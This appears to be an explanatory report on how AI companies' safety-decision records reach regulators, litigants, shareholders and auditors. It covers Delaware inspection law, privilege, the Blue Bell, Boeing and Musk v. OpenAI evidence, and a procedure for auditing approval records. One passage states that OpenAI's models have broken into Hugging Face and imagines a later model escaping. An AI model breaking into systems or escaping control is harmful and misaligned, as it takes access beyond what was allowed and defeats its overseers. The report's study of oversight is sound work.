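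California would receive nothing about the disagreement automatically, because the quarterly summaries concern internal use and this was a public release. The transparency report must summarise the risk assessment, but the company could include the monitor's 88% success rate and leave out the recommendation. If the company also claimed that its safety experts had approved the release, the attorney general could treat that as a materially false statement. The five-year retention rule would require the company to keep the recommendation only if it had published a redacted version.

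A member of the safety group could report directly to California's attorney general. Her legal position would be strong if she reasonably believed that the missed attacks created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It would be weaker if she merely thought the release unwise, because a company may legally overrule an advisory group. She would then need to identify a violation, such as the company's failure to document why it accepted the risk, as its California framework promised it would.

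New York's Act would not yet apply on the day of the release. If the same thing happened in February 2027, the company would have to publish its framework and a transparency report, but probably not the recommendation. The state might learn of the disagreement only through an employee, an investigation after an incident, or a rule the new office had made by then.

The FTC could demand the three pages if the company had told customers that the monitor was reliable. If the company were Anthropic or OpenAI, the October demands might already cover the recommendation as a document about safeguards, depending on the dates they specify. The FTC can also question the chief executive under oath. "Noted, we are going ahead" contains no reasons, so testimony may be the only way to learn why the chief executive overruled the group, though by then the chief executive will have had months to prepare an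 answer.

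## What courts and shareholders may obtain

The safety group's memo in that example could also reach people outside government. Anyone who sues the company over harm from the model can demand relevant documents, a process American lawyers call discovery. A shareholder can demand to inspect the company's books before suing for damages. Discovery would probably produce the memo, but an inspection probably would not, because the memo went to the chief executive and never reached the board.

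### Documents in a lawsuit

In a US federal court, each side can demand any document that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute, unless a legal privilege protects it. This includes emails, chat messages, drafts and test logs. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in a deposition. If a criminal used the new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers could ask for every message about the monitor that missed 12 attacks.

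The hospital would first need a valid legal claim, and judges often delay discovery until they have decided whether it has one. A citizen who merely thinks the release was reckless has no claim. Most lawsuits settle before trial, and then the public may never see the documents.

A company must also preserve anything relevant once it reasonably expects to be sued. If it deletes electronic files to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the files were unfavourable to the company. These rules do not help if the company deleted the memo as part of a routine purge a year before the attack on the hospital.

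### Inspecting a Delaware company's books

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives directors a broad inspection right and shareholders a much narrower one. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) narrowed the shareholders' right further in March 2025. The state's Supreme Court upheld the legislation in February 2026, according to Montgomery's *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework* (2026).

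A shareholder must make her demand in writing and under oath, describe the records she wants, and give a purpose reasonably related to her interest as a shareholder. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if she has some evidence for her suspicion, but curiosity or disagreement with a board's decision does not, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A shareholder who only thinks Anthropic should not have released a model could not obtain records, but one with evidence that executives hid staff criticism from the directors could demand them. Her evidence could include press reports, since the Delaware Supreme Court accepted in March 2026 that reporting based on confidential sources can help, according to the law firm McCarter & English.

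The statute lists nine kinds of record. Most concern ownership and finance, such as the charter, the bylaws, recent annual accounts and agreements that give particular shareholders control rights. The important records for safety decisions are the minutes and recorded actions of the board and its committees, and the materials they received "in connection with actions taken". The company may redact passages unrelated to the shareholder's purpose and require her to keep the rest confidential.

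The words about actions affect which of Anthropic's Risk Reports a shareholder can obtain. A Risk Report that needs the board's approval because of marginal risk is plainly on the list. The directors might not act on other Risk Reports, so Anthropic could argue that a shareholder has no right to those.

The table shows how the list applies to records from earlier sections. The entries are interpretations of the statute, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them.

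| Record | On the shareholder's list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of Anthropic's board | Yes | The statute names board minutes |
| Risk Report that the board must approve | Yes | The board acts on it |
| Risk Report that the board only receives | Arguable | There may be no board action |
| Anthropic's quarterly noncompliance update | Arguable | There may be no board action |
| SAG recommendation to OpenAI's leadership | No, unless the corporation's board also used it for a decision | It goes to executives |
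| Minutes of OpenAI's SSC | Probably not | They belong to the Foundation, which is not a subsidiary of the corporation |
| Engineers' messages and test logs | No | They are not board materials |

A shareholder who wants a record that is not on the list must, without having seen it, show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential to her purpose.

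### When the minutes are missing

If a company has no board minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". The legislature did not define the term, so a magistrate in the Delaware Court of Chancery defined it in *Moran v. UNATION, Inc* (2025). A document qualifies if it contains substantially the same information as the missing minutes and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions.

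Moran, a former chief executive of the company, said it had refused to show him board materials even while he ran it. The magistrate inferred that some of these materials probably did not exist, and granted him any document that reflected the board's deliberations or decisions. The company never defended the case, so nobody argued for a narrower definition of board materials.

A company whose minutes lack detail may be better protected than one with no minutes. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* (2026), shareholders investigating the sale of a software company said the minutes noted that the board had gone into closed session but not what it discussed there. They asked for emails and notes to fill the gap. The magistrate refused because they had not proved that such materials existed and were essential, but ordered the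 company to hand over financial forecasts that the board had reviewed.

By the same logic, if a board approved a dangerous model with just the words "Release approved", a shareholder might get only that line and any papers the board used. This is a flaw in the statute because it gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise boards to keep their minutes short. Directors who follow that advice take a different risk, as the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing discovered.

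### What the records cost the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing

Blue Bell Creameries, a private American ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria. Three people died, and in 2015 the company recalled all its products. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, inspected the company's books and then sued its directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. According to VanHofwegen, management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and Marchand said the board's minutes for that year never mentioned them.

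Delaware directors must try in good faith to set up a way of monitoring their company's central risks, and must not ignore serious warnings. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists what Blue Bell lacked: a committee on food safety, a procedure for bringing concerns to the board, and a regular schedule for discussing them. The directors replied that government inspectors regularly visited the plants, but the Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that following regulations does not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. In June 2019 it inferred from the alleged facts that the board may have had no monitoring system, and let the case proceed. The parties later settled for $60 million.

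Boeing's board faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing gave the shareholders more than 630,000 pages before they filed their main complaint. According to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, the court concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no proper system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the crashes.

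The court also thought it reasonable to infer from the 630,000 pages that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist", as Weil (2021) quotes it. If a director had asked a good question about the aircraft's software and nobody had written it down, the court would assume at that stage that she had not asked. The claims against Boeing's officers failed, but those against the directors largely survived, and the case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

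Neither case went to trial. The judges assumed the shareholders' factual allegations were true and decided only whether the suits could continue. Still, the rulings show that omissions from the minutes can prevent directors from getting the early dismissal they would normally hope for.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Shareholders who sue over failed oversight usually do so on the company's behalf, to recover its losses. Blue Bell, for example, had to shut its plants, and Boeing lost billions. A company that overrules its safety group and has no accident has lost nothing, so its directors would probably not face such a suit, however reckless the decision was. The threat of a suit is therefore a poor way to make companies record near misses.

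Anthropic and OpenAI are also much better organised than Blue Bell was. Anthropic's board receives regular reports and OpenAI has a safety committee, so it would be hard to argue that either company has no monitoring system. The Boeing board's conduct between the two crashes is a closer comparison. OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face. If a later model escaped in a similar way and did serious damage, a court would ask what the directors did after the first incident.

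The minutes of OpenAI's corporate board could be misleading because the SSC belongs to the Foundation. They might contain little about safety even if the committee had done excellent work. The company could prevent this by giving the corporation's board a short written account of each SSC review, which shareholders could then obtain.

In these cases, courts examine mainly whether directors paid attention, and much less whether they judged well. A board that spent three hours on a worthless evaluation and kept a full record of the discussion would probably win in court.

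### Public benefit corporations and a stock listing

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Section 220 applies to these companies too, and a shareholder could reasonably argue that checking whether the directors balanced all three is a proper purpose.

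The other people whose interests the directors must weigh have no right to inspect anything or to sue to enforce the balancing duty. Only shareholders can bring that suit, and they must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest will usually win, so good minutes help them here too.

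Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for its November listing (Anthropic, 2026), so $2 million would buy about 24,100 of them. The shares in the offering alone were worth about $81 billion, so 2% of the whole company would have cost well over $1.6 billion. The listing therefore made such a suit possible for many more investors.

Listing also gives many more people the right to ask to inspect the company's records. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for ordinary investors. A shareholder needs only one share to demand an inspection, even though the founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote. However, someone who first bought shares in November generally cannot sue on the company's behalf over a decision it made in August.

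Some employees may also gain access. Private companies often ask staff who accept stock options to waive their inspection rights, and standard waivers expire when the company goes public. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's staff signed such a waiver.

Investors in a listed company can also bring a class action for securities fraud if its public statements about safety misled them and the share price later fell. They normally can't get discovery until a judge has refused to dismiss the case.

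A listing would have the same effects at OpenAI Group. But the OpenAI Foundation is already a shareholder, so it could demand the corporation's board minutes now. This would be a useful fallback if management disputed the SSC's power to require information.

### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. A California jury rejected his case on May 18, 2026, but the lawsuit made public some of what OpenAI's directors had read before they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The verdict did not settle whether they were right to dismiss him.

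The most important document from the time is a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent to the independent directors that autumn. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* quotes its first page, where he accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had already discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and at least one of them had asked him to collect supporting screenshots.

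The memo is good evidence of what the directors knew when they voted, but weaker evidence of what Altman did, because Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from another executive, Mira Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. A copy survived, but a company should have a reliable way to preserve a document that helped remove its chief executive.

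Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the court he had gathered evidence for about a year before the vote. Murati said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Both were describing events from more than two years earlier, and Sutskever had since expressed regret, voted to reinstate Altman and founded a rival company. Their testimony may still be true, but a message from 2023 would be better evidence of what Altman said that year. OpenAI's lawyer also used documents in court to contradict Musk's testimony.

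The evidence about safety decisions is thinner. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. Former employees have said that Microsoft began testing the model there without waiting for approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. But WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation, in March 2024.

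These accounts can be consistent if the directors were worried that nobody had told them about the deployment, not that the model was dangerous. The joint board's approval form, or a dated message about its absence, would help settle the question. Zico Kolter's testimony about the SSC's two formal requests for a delay is also a recollection, but the Foundation should have the requests in writing.

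### Protective orders

A court can issue a protective order that limits who may read the documents in a lawsuit and what they may do with them. The order can restrict the most sensitive files to the other side's lawyers and experts. If the other side is a competitor, its lawyers can then examine a safety report without their client learning how to train a better model.

The public sees much less than the lawyers do. Documents exchanged before a trial usually stay private unless somebody files them with the court or shows them to a jury. The judge can still seal passages that contain real trade secrets, but a company needs stronger reasons for secrecy at that stage. Journalists can ask the judge to unseal those passages. The records that became public in Musk's case therefore partly reflect what each side's lawyers thought would help them win.

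### Why copying a lawyer is not enough

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that the privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer that a monitor missed 12 of 100 attacks in a test, the company may withhold the email but not the test result.

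Federal courts in California decide whether attorney-client privilege protects a communication by looking at its primary purpose. The safety group wrote its memo so that the chief executive could decide whether to release a model, and would have written it even if the company had no lawyers. Adding the general counsel to the list of recipients does not change the memo's purpose. If one paragraph asks whether the release would break California law, the company can redact that paragraph and hand over the rest.

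In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of trying this anyway, alleging that it had trained staff to copy lawyers into sensitive business emails and add a request for advice. The judge declined to penalise Google. But if a lawyer receives hundreds of such emails and never answers them, the requests are poor evidence that anyone wanted legal advice.

A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, its lawyers oversaw an outside firm's investigation, and the bank argued that this rule covered the resulting report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, largely because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even if it had not expected a lawsuit. An AI company whose framework calls for a root cause analysis after every serious incident would have the same difficulty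 protecting those analyses.

Shareholders can sometimes obtain even real legal advice that is covered by privilege. In a 2014 case about alleged bribery at Walmart's Mexican business, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders see some privileged documents because they had shown good cause, which is a narrow exception to the privilege. A company can lose the privilege by showing legal advice to outsiders, which gives it a reason to keep such advice from assessors like METR.

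A company that withholds documents as privileged normally has to list them in a privilege log, with the date, author, recipients and a short description of each. In the hospital's lawsuit, the log would show that the safety group had written to the chief executive two days before the release. The hospital's lawyers could then ask the judge to read the three pages privately and decide whether they contain any legal advice.

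## Checking that the records are complete and true

The hospital's lawyers would read the safety group's memo only after an attack. A director, trustee or auditor can check a company's records before anything goes wrong, and can look at decisions that would never come up in a lawsuit. They need to check that every decision has the records it should have, because a company could keep honest records of only half its decisions. They also need to check that the records match what happened, because a file could contain all the right signatures for a review that nobody carried out.

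The procedure below has five steps. Under Delaware law, a director can insist on seeing most of the documents. A trustee or auditor should agree on access in writing before starting, including the right to report any refusal.

### Step one: list the decisions without relying on the safety team

The checker should make her own list of releases, major internal deployments and framework changes before she asks for the safety team's register of approvals, because the register won't include a release that bypassed the team.

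Public releases are easy to find in announcements, price lists and notes for software developers. For internal deployments, the checker can ask the IT department when staff first got access to each model and compare the answer with the bills for computing power. For framework changes, Anthropic's policy page lists the date each version took effect. But Anthropic posted its revised noncompliance policy weeks after giving it to staff, so she should also ask the legal department for the internal dates.

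Decisions to hold a model back are the hardest to find because nobody announces them. Research managers should be able to say which finished models never shipped.

OpenAI's directors were reportedly unaware of a deployment on two occasions because they relied on management to tell them. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, says the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

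The other case is Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. According to the New Yorker investigation that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Sam Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. McCauley later testified about growing doubts that the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the business, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

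A checker could have learned of ChatGPT's release from the technology news, but she would have had to ask Microsoft to find out about the test in India. Her list should therefore include what the company's partners do with its models.

### Step two: trace each decision to its papers

For each decision on her list, the checker should look for the report, the recommendation, the sign-off and the notice to the board. She should ask for the documents themselves, because she is trying to verify the assurance that they exist.

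Toner reportedly did this at OpenAI. In winter 2022, Altman assured the directors that the safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" GPT-4 features. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, takes the same numbers from Hagey's reporting, so the two summaries count as one source.

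The New Yorker's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, give a second account. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), they found that Toner had asked for the documentation and discovered that the most controversial features had no approval. The two accounts are consistent, but Hagey and the New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same former directors.

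Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to these issues, and pointed to an outside review that had found the board did not fire Altman over product safety. That reply addresses why the directors acted, but not how many features the committee had approved. Altman may have misremembered or counted an informal yes as an approval. The committee's approval forms would show which features it had cleared, whatever he believed at the time.

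A checker can also use public statements to find out about documents she would not otherwise know exist. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed a "comprehensive internal report" on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It has not committed to publishing the report, but a director could ask for it and see whether it is as comprehensive as the company says.

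### Step three: compare dates, versions and claims

The checker should next compare the internal papers with the published document. She should take the date of each signature from the computer system that stored it, since anyone can type an earlier date on a form. She should also confirm that the company released the same model the group tested, and that the group applied the framework in force at the time.

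Then she should compare the claims in the private and public versions. METR did this with Anthropic's August risk report and found more doubt in the private version.

Minutes need checking against other records too. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) describes a Delaware case, *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Lane*, in which the court had both the official minutes and AI-generated transcripts of the same board meetings. An investor had tried to replace the whole board of a public company, and the board had rejected the investor's nominees. According to the minutes of one meeting, the board adopted a defensive measure to protect stockholders, but in the transcript the chairman called the measure "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position".

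The court ruled for the investor in August 2026. The judge cited the transcripts when assessing the board's motives, but they did not decide the case. Nobody seems to have contested their accuracy, although AI transcription makes mistakes.

Sidley Austin warns that a full transcript can mislead, because directors ask provocative questions they don't mean as opinions. It also warns that recording every remark may discourage frank debate. Both are good reasons not to transcribe every meeting. But if a transcript exists, the checker should read it. Where it differs from the minutes, she should ask the people who attended before deciding which is right.

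### Step four: look for dissent and talk to people who have left

Something can go wrong even when all the records are in order. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the joint safety board. The company's top lawyer denied saying so, according to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting.

Murati has since given a similar account under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had told her the truth in saying that the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. She had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). AI Directory adds that she made sure the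 model went through the safety board anyway.

This evidence is stronger than that about the three GPT-4 features, because Murati had spoken to both men herself and testified under penalty of perjury. She now runs a rival company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, so she does not seem to hold a grudge. Her testimony establishes that the two accounts differed but not why. Kwon might have made a narrow remark that Altman took too broadly. thezvi, who is very critical of Altman, thinks skipping the review would not have been a crazy decision in itself. Altman does not seem to have published a detailed answer about either GPT-4 Turbo or the three features.

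If Murati is right, the safety board did review GPT-4 Turbo, and a checker who traced the papers would find the review and move on. The checker would have to talk to the people involved to learn that someone had claimed an exemption. Companies could make such claims easier to check with a rule that legal advice to skip a safety step counts only if the lawyer who gave it puts it in writing.

Former employees are worth interviewing because they no longer depend on the company for a promotion, but they may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say. According to thezvi, OpenAI once threatened to take back departing employees' equity to enforce nondisclosure agreements that the employees had to keep secret. OpenAI abandoned the threat in 2024 after it became public. Before the interviews begin, the company should release former staff in writing from any duty that would stop them from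 talking to the checker.

She could ask each of them which decision she should examine and where they wrote down any objection. An answer such as "I emailed the chair in March" gives her something to look for. If the email isn't in the file, either the file is incomplete or the email never existed, in which case she should be careful with that witness.

She should also ask people who voted whether the minutes record their votes correctly. When OpenAI first set up its for-profit arm, the director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time show that he voted against it, according to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes. A lawyer for the board said a dissent might give someone a reason to investigate the new structure, and the minutes list Karnofsky as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him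 abstaining, and produced the minutes. The minutes add little, since their accuracy is in dispute. The employees' memories and the notes are both better evidence, but they conflict. Emailing each director the day after the meeting to confirm their vote would have prevented the argument.

### Counting the results: an invented sample

The following numbers are invented. A checker lists 40 decisions that a company made in a year and, for each one, looks for a sign-off, its date and the reasons.

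| Test | Decisions that pass | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains a sign-off | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| The signature predates the action | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| The file contains the reasons | 12 of 40 | 30% |

In six of the 36 signed cases, the approver signed after the company had already acted, so the signature could not have prevented the action. For 28 of the 40 decisions, a successor could not tell why the company went ahead. If the company published only the first rate, it would look well run despite these problems.

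The results could be even worse than the table shows, because the 12 decisions with recorded reasons may not all be among the 30 signed on time. The other ten decisions were signed late or not at all. If all ten have recorded reasons, only two decisions (5%) pass every test. If all 12 decisions with reasons were signed on time, 30% pass. The checker should therefore keep one row per decision and count how many pass every test, rather than report only the separate rates.

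The first rate also depends on the source of the list in step one. If she had taken her list from the safety team's register of sign-offs, it would have omitted the four unsigned decisions, and she would have reported 36 out of 36.

Sampling could mislead her in a similar way. If she picked ten of the 40 decisions at random, the chance of missing all four unsigned ones would be (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%. With only 40 decisions, she should check them all. If a company had thousands of security alerts, she would have to sample those, but she should still examine every major release.

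A perfect score would not show that the decisions were wise. The importance of the failures matters more than their number, because one missing signature on the most capable model of the year could be a serious breach, while four on small software updates are minor lapses.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Some patterns deserve a closer look, but each of them can have an ordinary cause.

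| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late signatures | The approval was a formality | The approver agreed by phone and signed later | A message from the day that mentions the agreement |
| Identical wording in many files | Staff copied an old justification | The releases were nearly the same, or lawyers supplied a standard sentence | Whether the test results and conditions change from file to file |
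| No dissent over many decisions | Staff are afraid to object, or somebody leaves objections out | The decisions were easy, or the authors fixed the problems in earlier drafts | Drafts, messages and interviews with former staff |
| Approvals known only by word of mouth | Nobody approved the step | A small group agreed and forgot to write it down | Separate accounts from each person who was there |

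An absence of dissent means more as the number of decisions grows. If about one decision in ten would normally draw a written objection, the probability of seeing none is about 35% over ten decisions and about 1.5% over 40. These figures assume that objections are independent, which is not quite true, since one unpopular model could provoke several. A long run without objections is still a reason to ask questions, but it is not proof that anyone hid anything.

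Approvals given only by word of mouth worry the people who went along with them least, because everyone who was present remembers them, and worry their successors most. The checker should ask each person who was present what the group approved and on what conditions, ideally before they have compared memories. If the accounts match, the company can add a note to the file, dated the day it is written. It should never create the missing form and backdate it, because that turns an oversight into a false record.

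### Step five: report the gaps and follow their correction

The report should go to someone who can order changes and who did not make the decisions in question. It should list the decisions checked, the documents found and any that the company refused to provide, because a recommendation the company withheld is a very different finding from one it does not have. Each gap needs a deadline and a post responsible for fixing it. The checker should return after a few months and look at new files to see whether anything has changed.

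Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its safety framework reported evaluations that missed their three-month deadline by three days. It also reported tests that lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The internal Capability Report had already disclosed that weakness, which is a good sign because its authors were criticising their own work.

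The review listed two other shortcomings. The company had replaced the autonomy tests specified in the policy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was required. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin in model scale that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by changing the policy. It extended the deadline to six months, removed the ambiguity and added a note about the margin. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it mainly changed what staff do, by tracking such gaps systematically. Changing a rule can be the right correction. Anthropic said the three extra days had produced better tests, and a deadline that forces people to rush is a bad one. But a company that changes the rule after every breach will always appear to comply, so a checker should record whether the company changed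 the rule or its practice.

A review like this can find a missed deadline, a skipped step or a weakness that somebody wrote down, but it is much less likely to find a breach that left no record or an objection that an employee was afraid to raise. It also cannot establish what the weak tests would have shown with better techniques, because that would require running them again. Anthropic did not publish a list of the commitments it had checked, so readers cannot tell whether four shortcomings is a small or large share of them.

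### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI commissioned a much bigger investigation after its board fired Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, where Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023).

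According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between him and the board, according to The Japan Times (2024). WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

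OpenAI has never published a full report on the inquiry, and there may not be one. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's investigation, reports that the inquiry produced no written report. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed orally, but a person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage that thezvi quotes. That person is anonymous, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the accusation.

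thezvi calls the investigation "mostly fake". That goes too far, because lawyers who interview dozens of people have done real work. The trouble is that nobody outside a small group can check what they concluded from it. OpenAI's directors have nevertheless relied on it in public. When Toner and McCauley criticised the company in 2024, Taylor and Summers replied that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required Altman's replacement, as quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

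The published findings also do not resolve the GPT-4 disputes. WilmerHale may have examined the committee's approvals and reached a view on whether Altman had misstated them, but OpenAI's summary does not include one.

Some board members told the New Yorker that questions about the review's integrity could lead to another investigation. Before commissioning one, they should ask WilmerHale whether it still has its interview notes and the documents it collected. If it does, a new team could write the missing report without relying on what people remember of 2022 and 2023. The new contract should require a written report to the full board, a list of the questions the investigators did not examine, and a retention period for their files.
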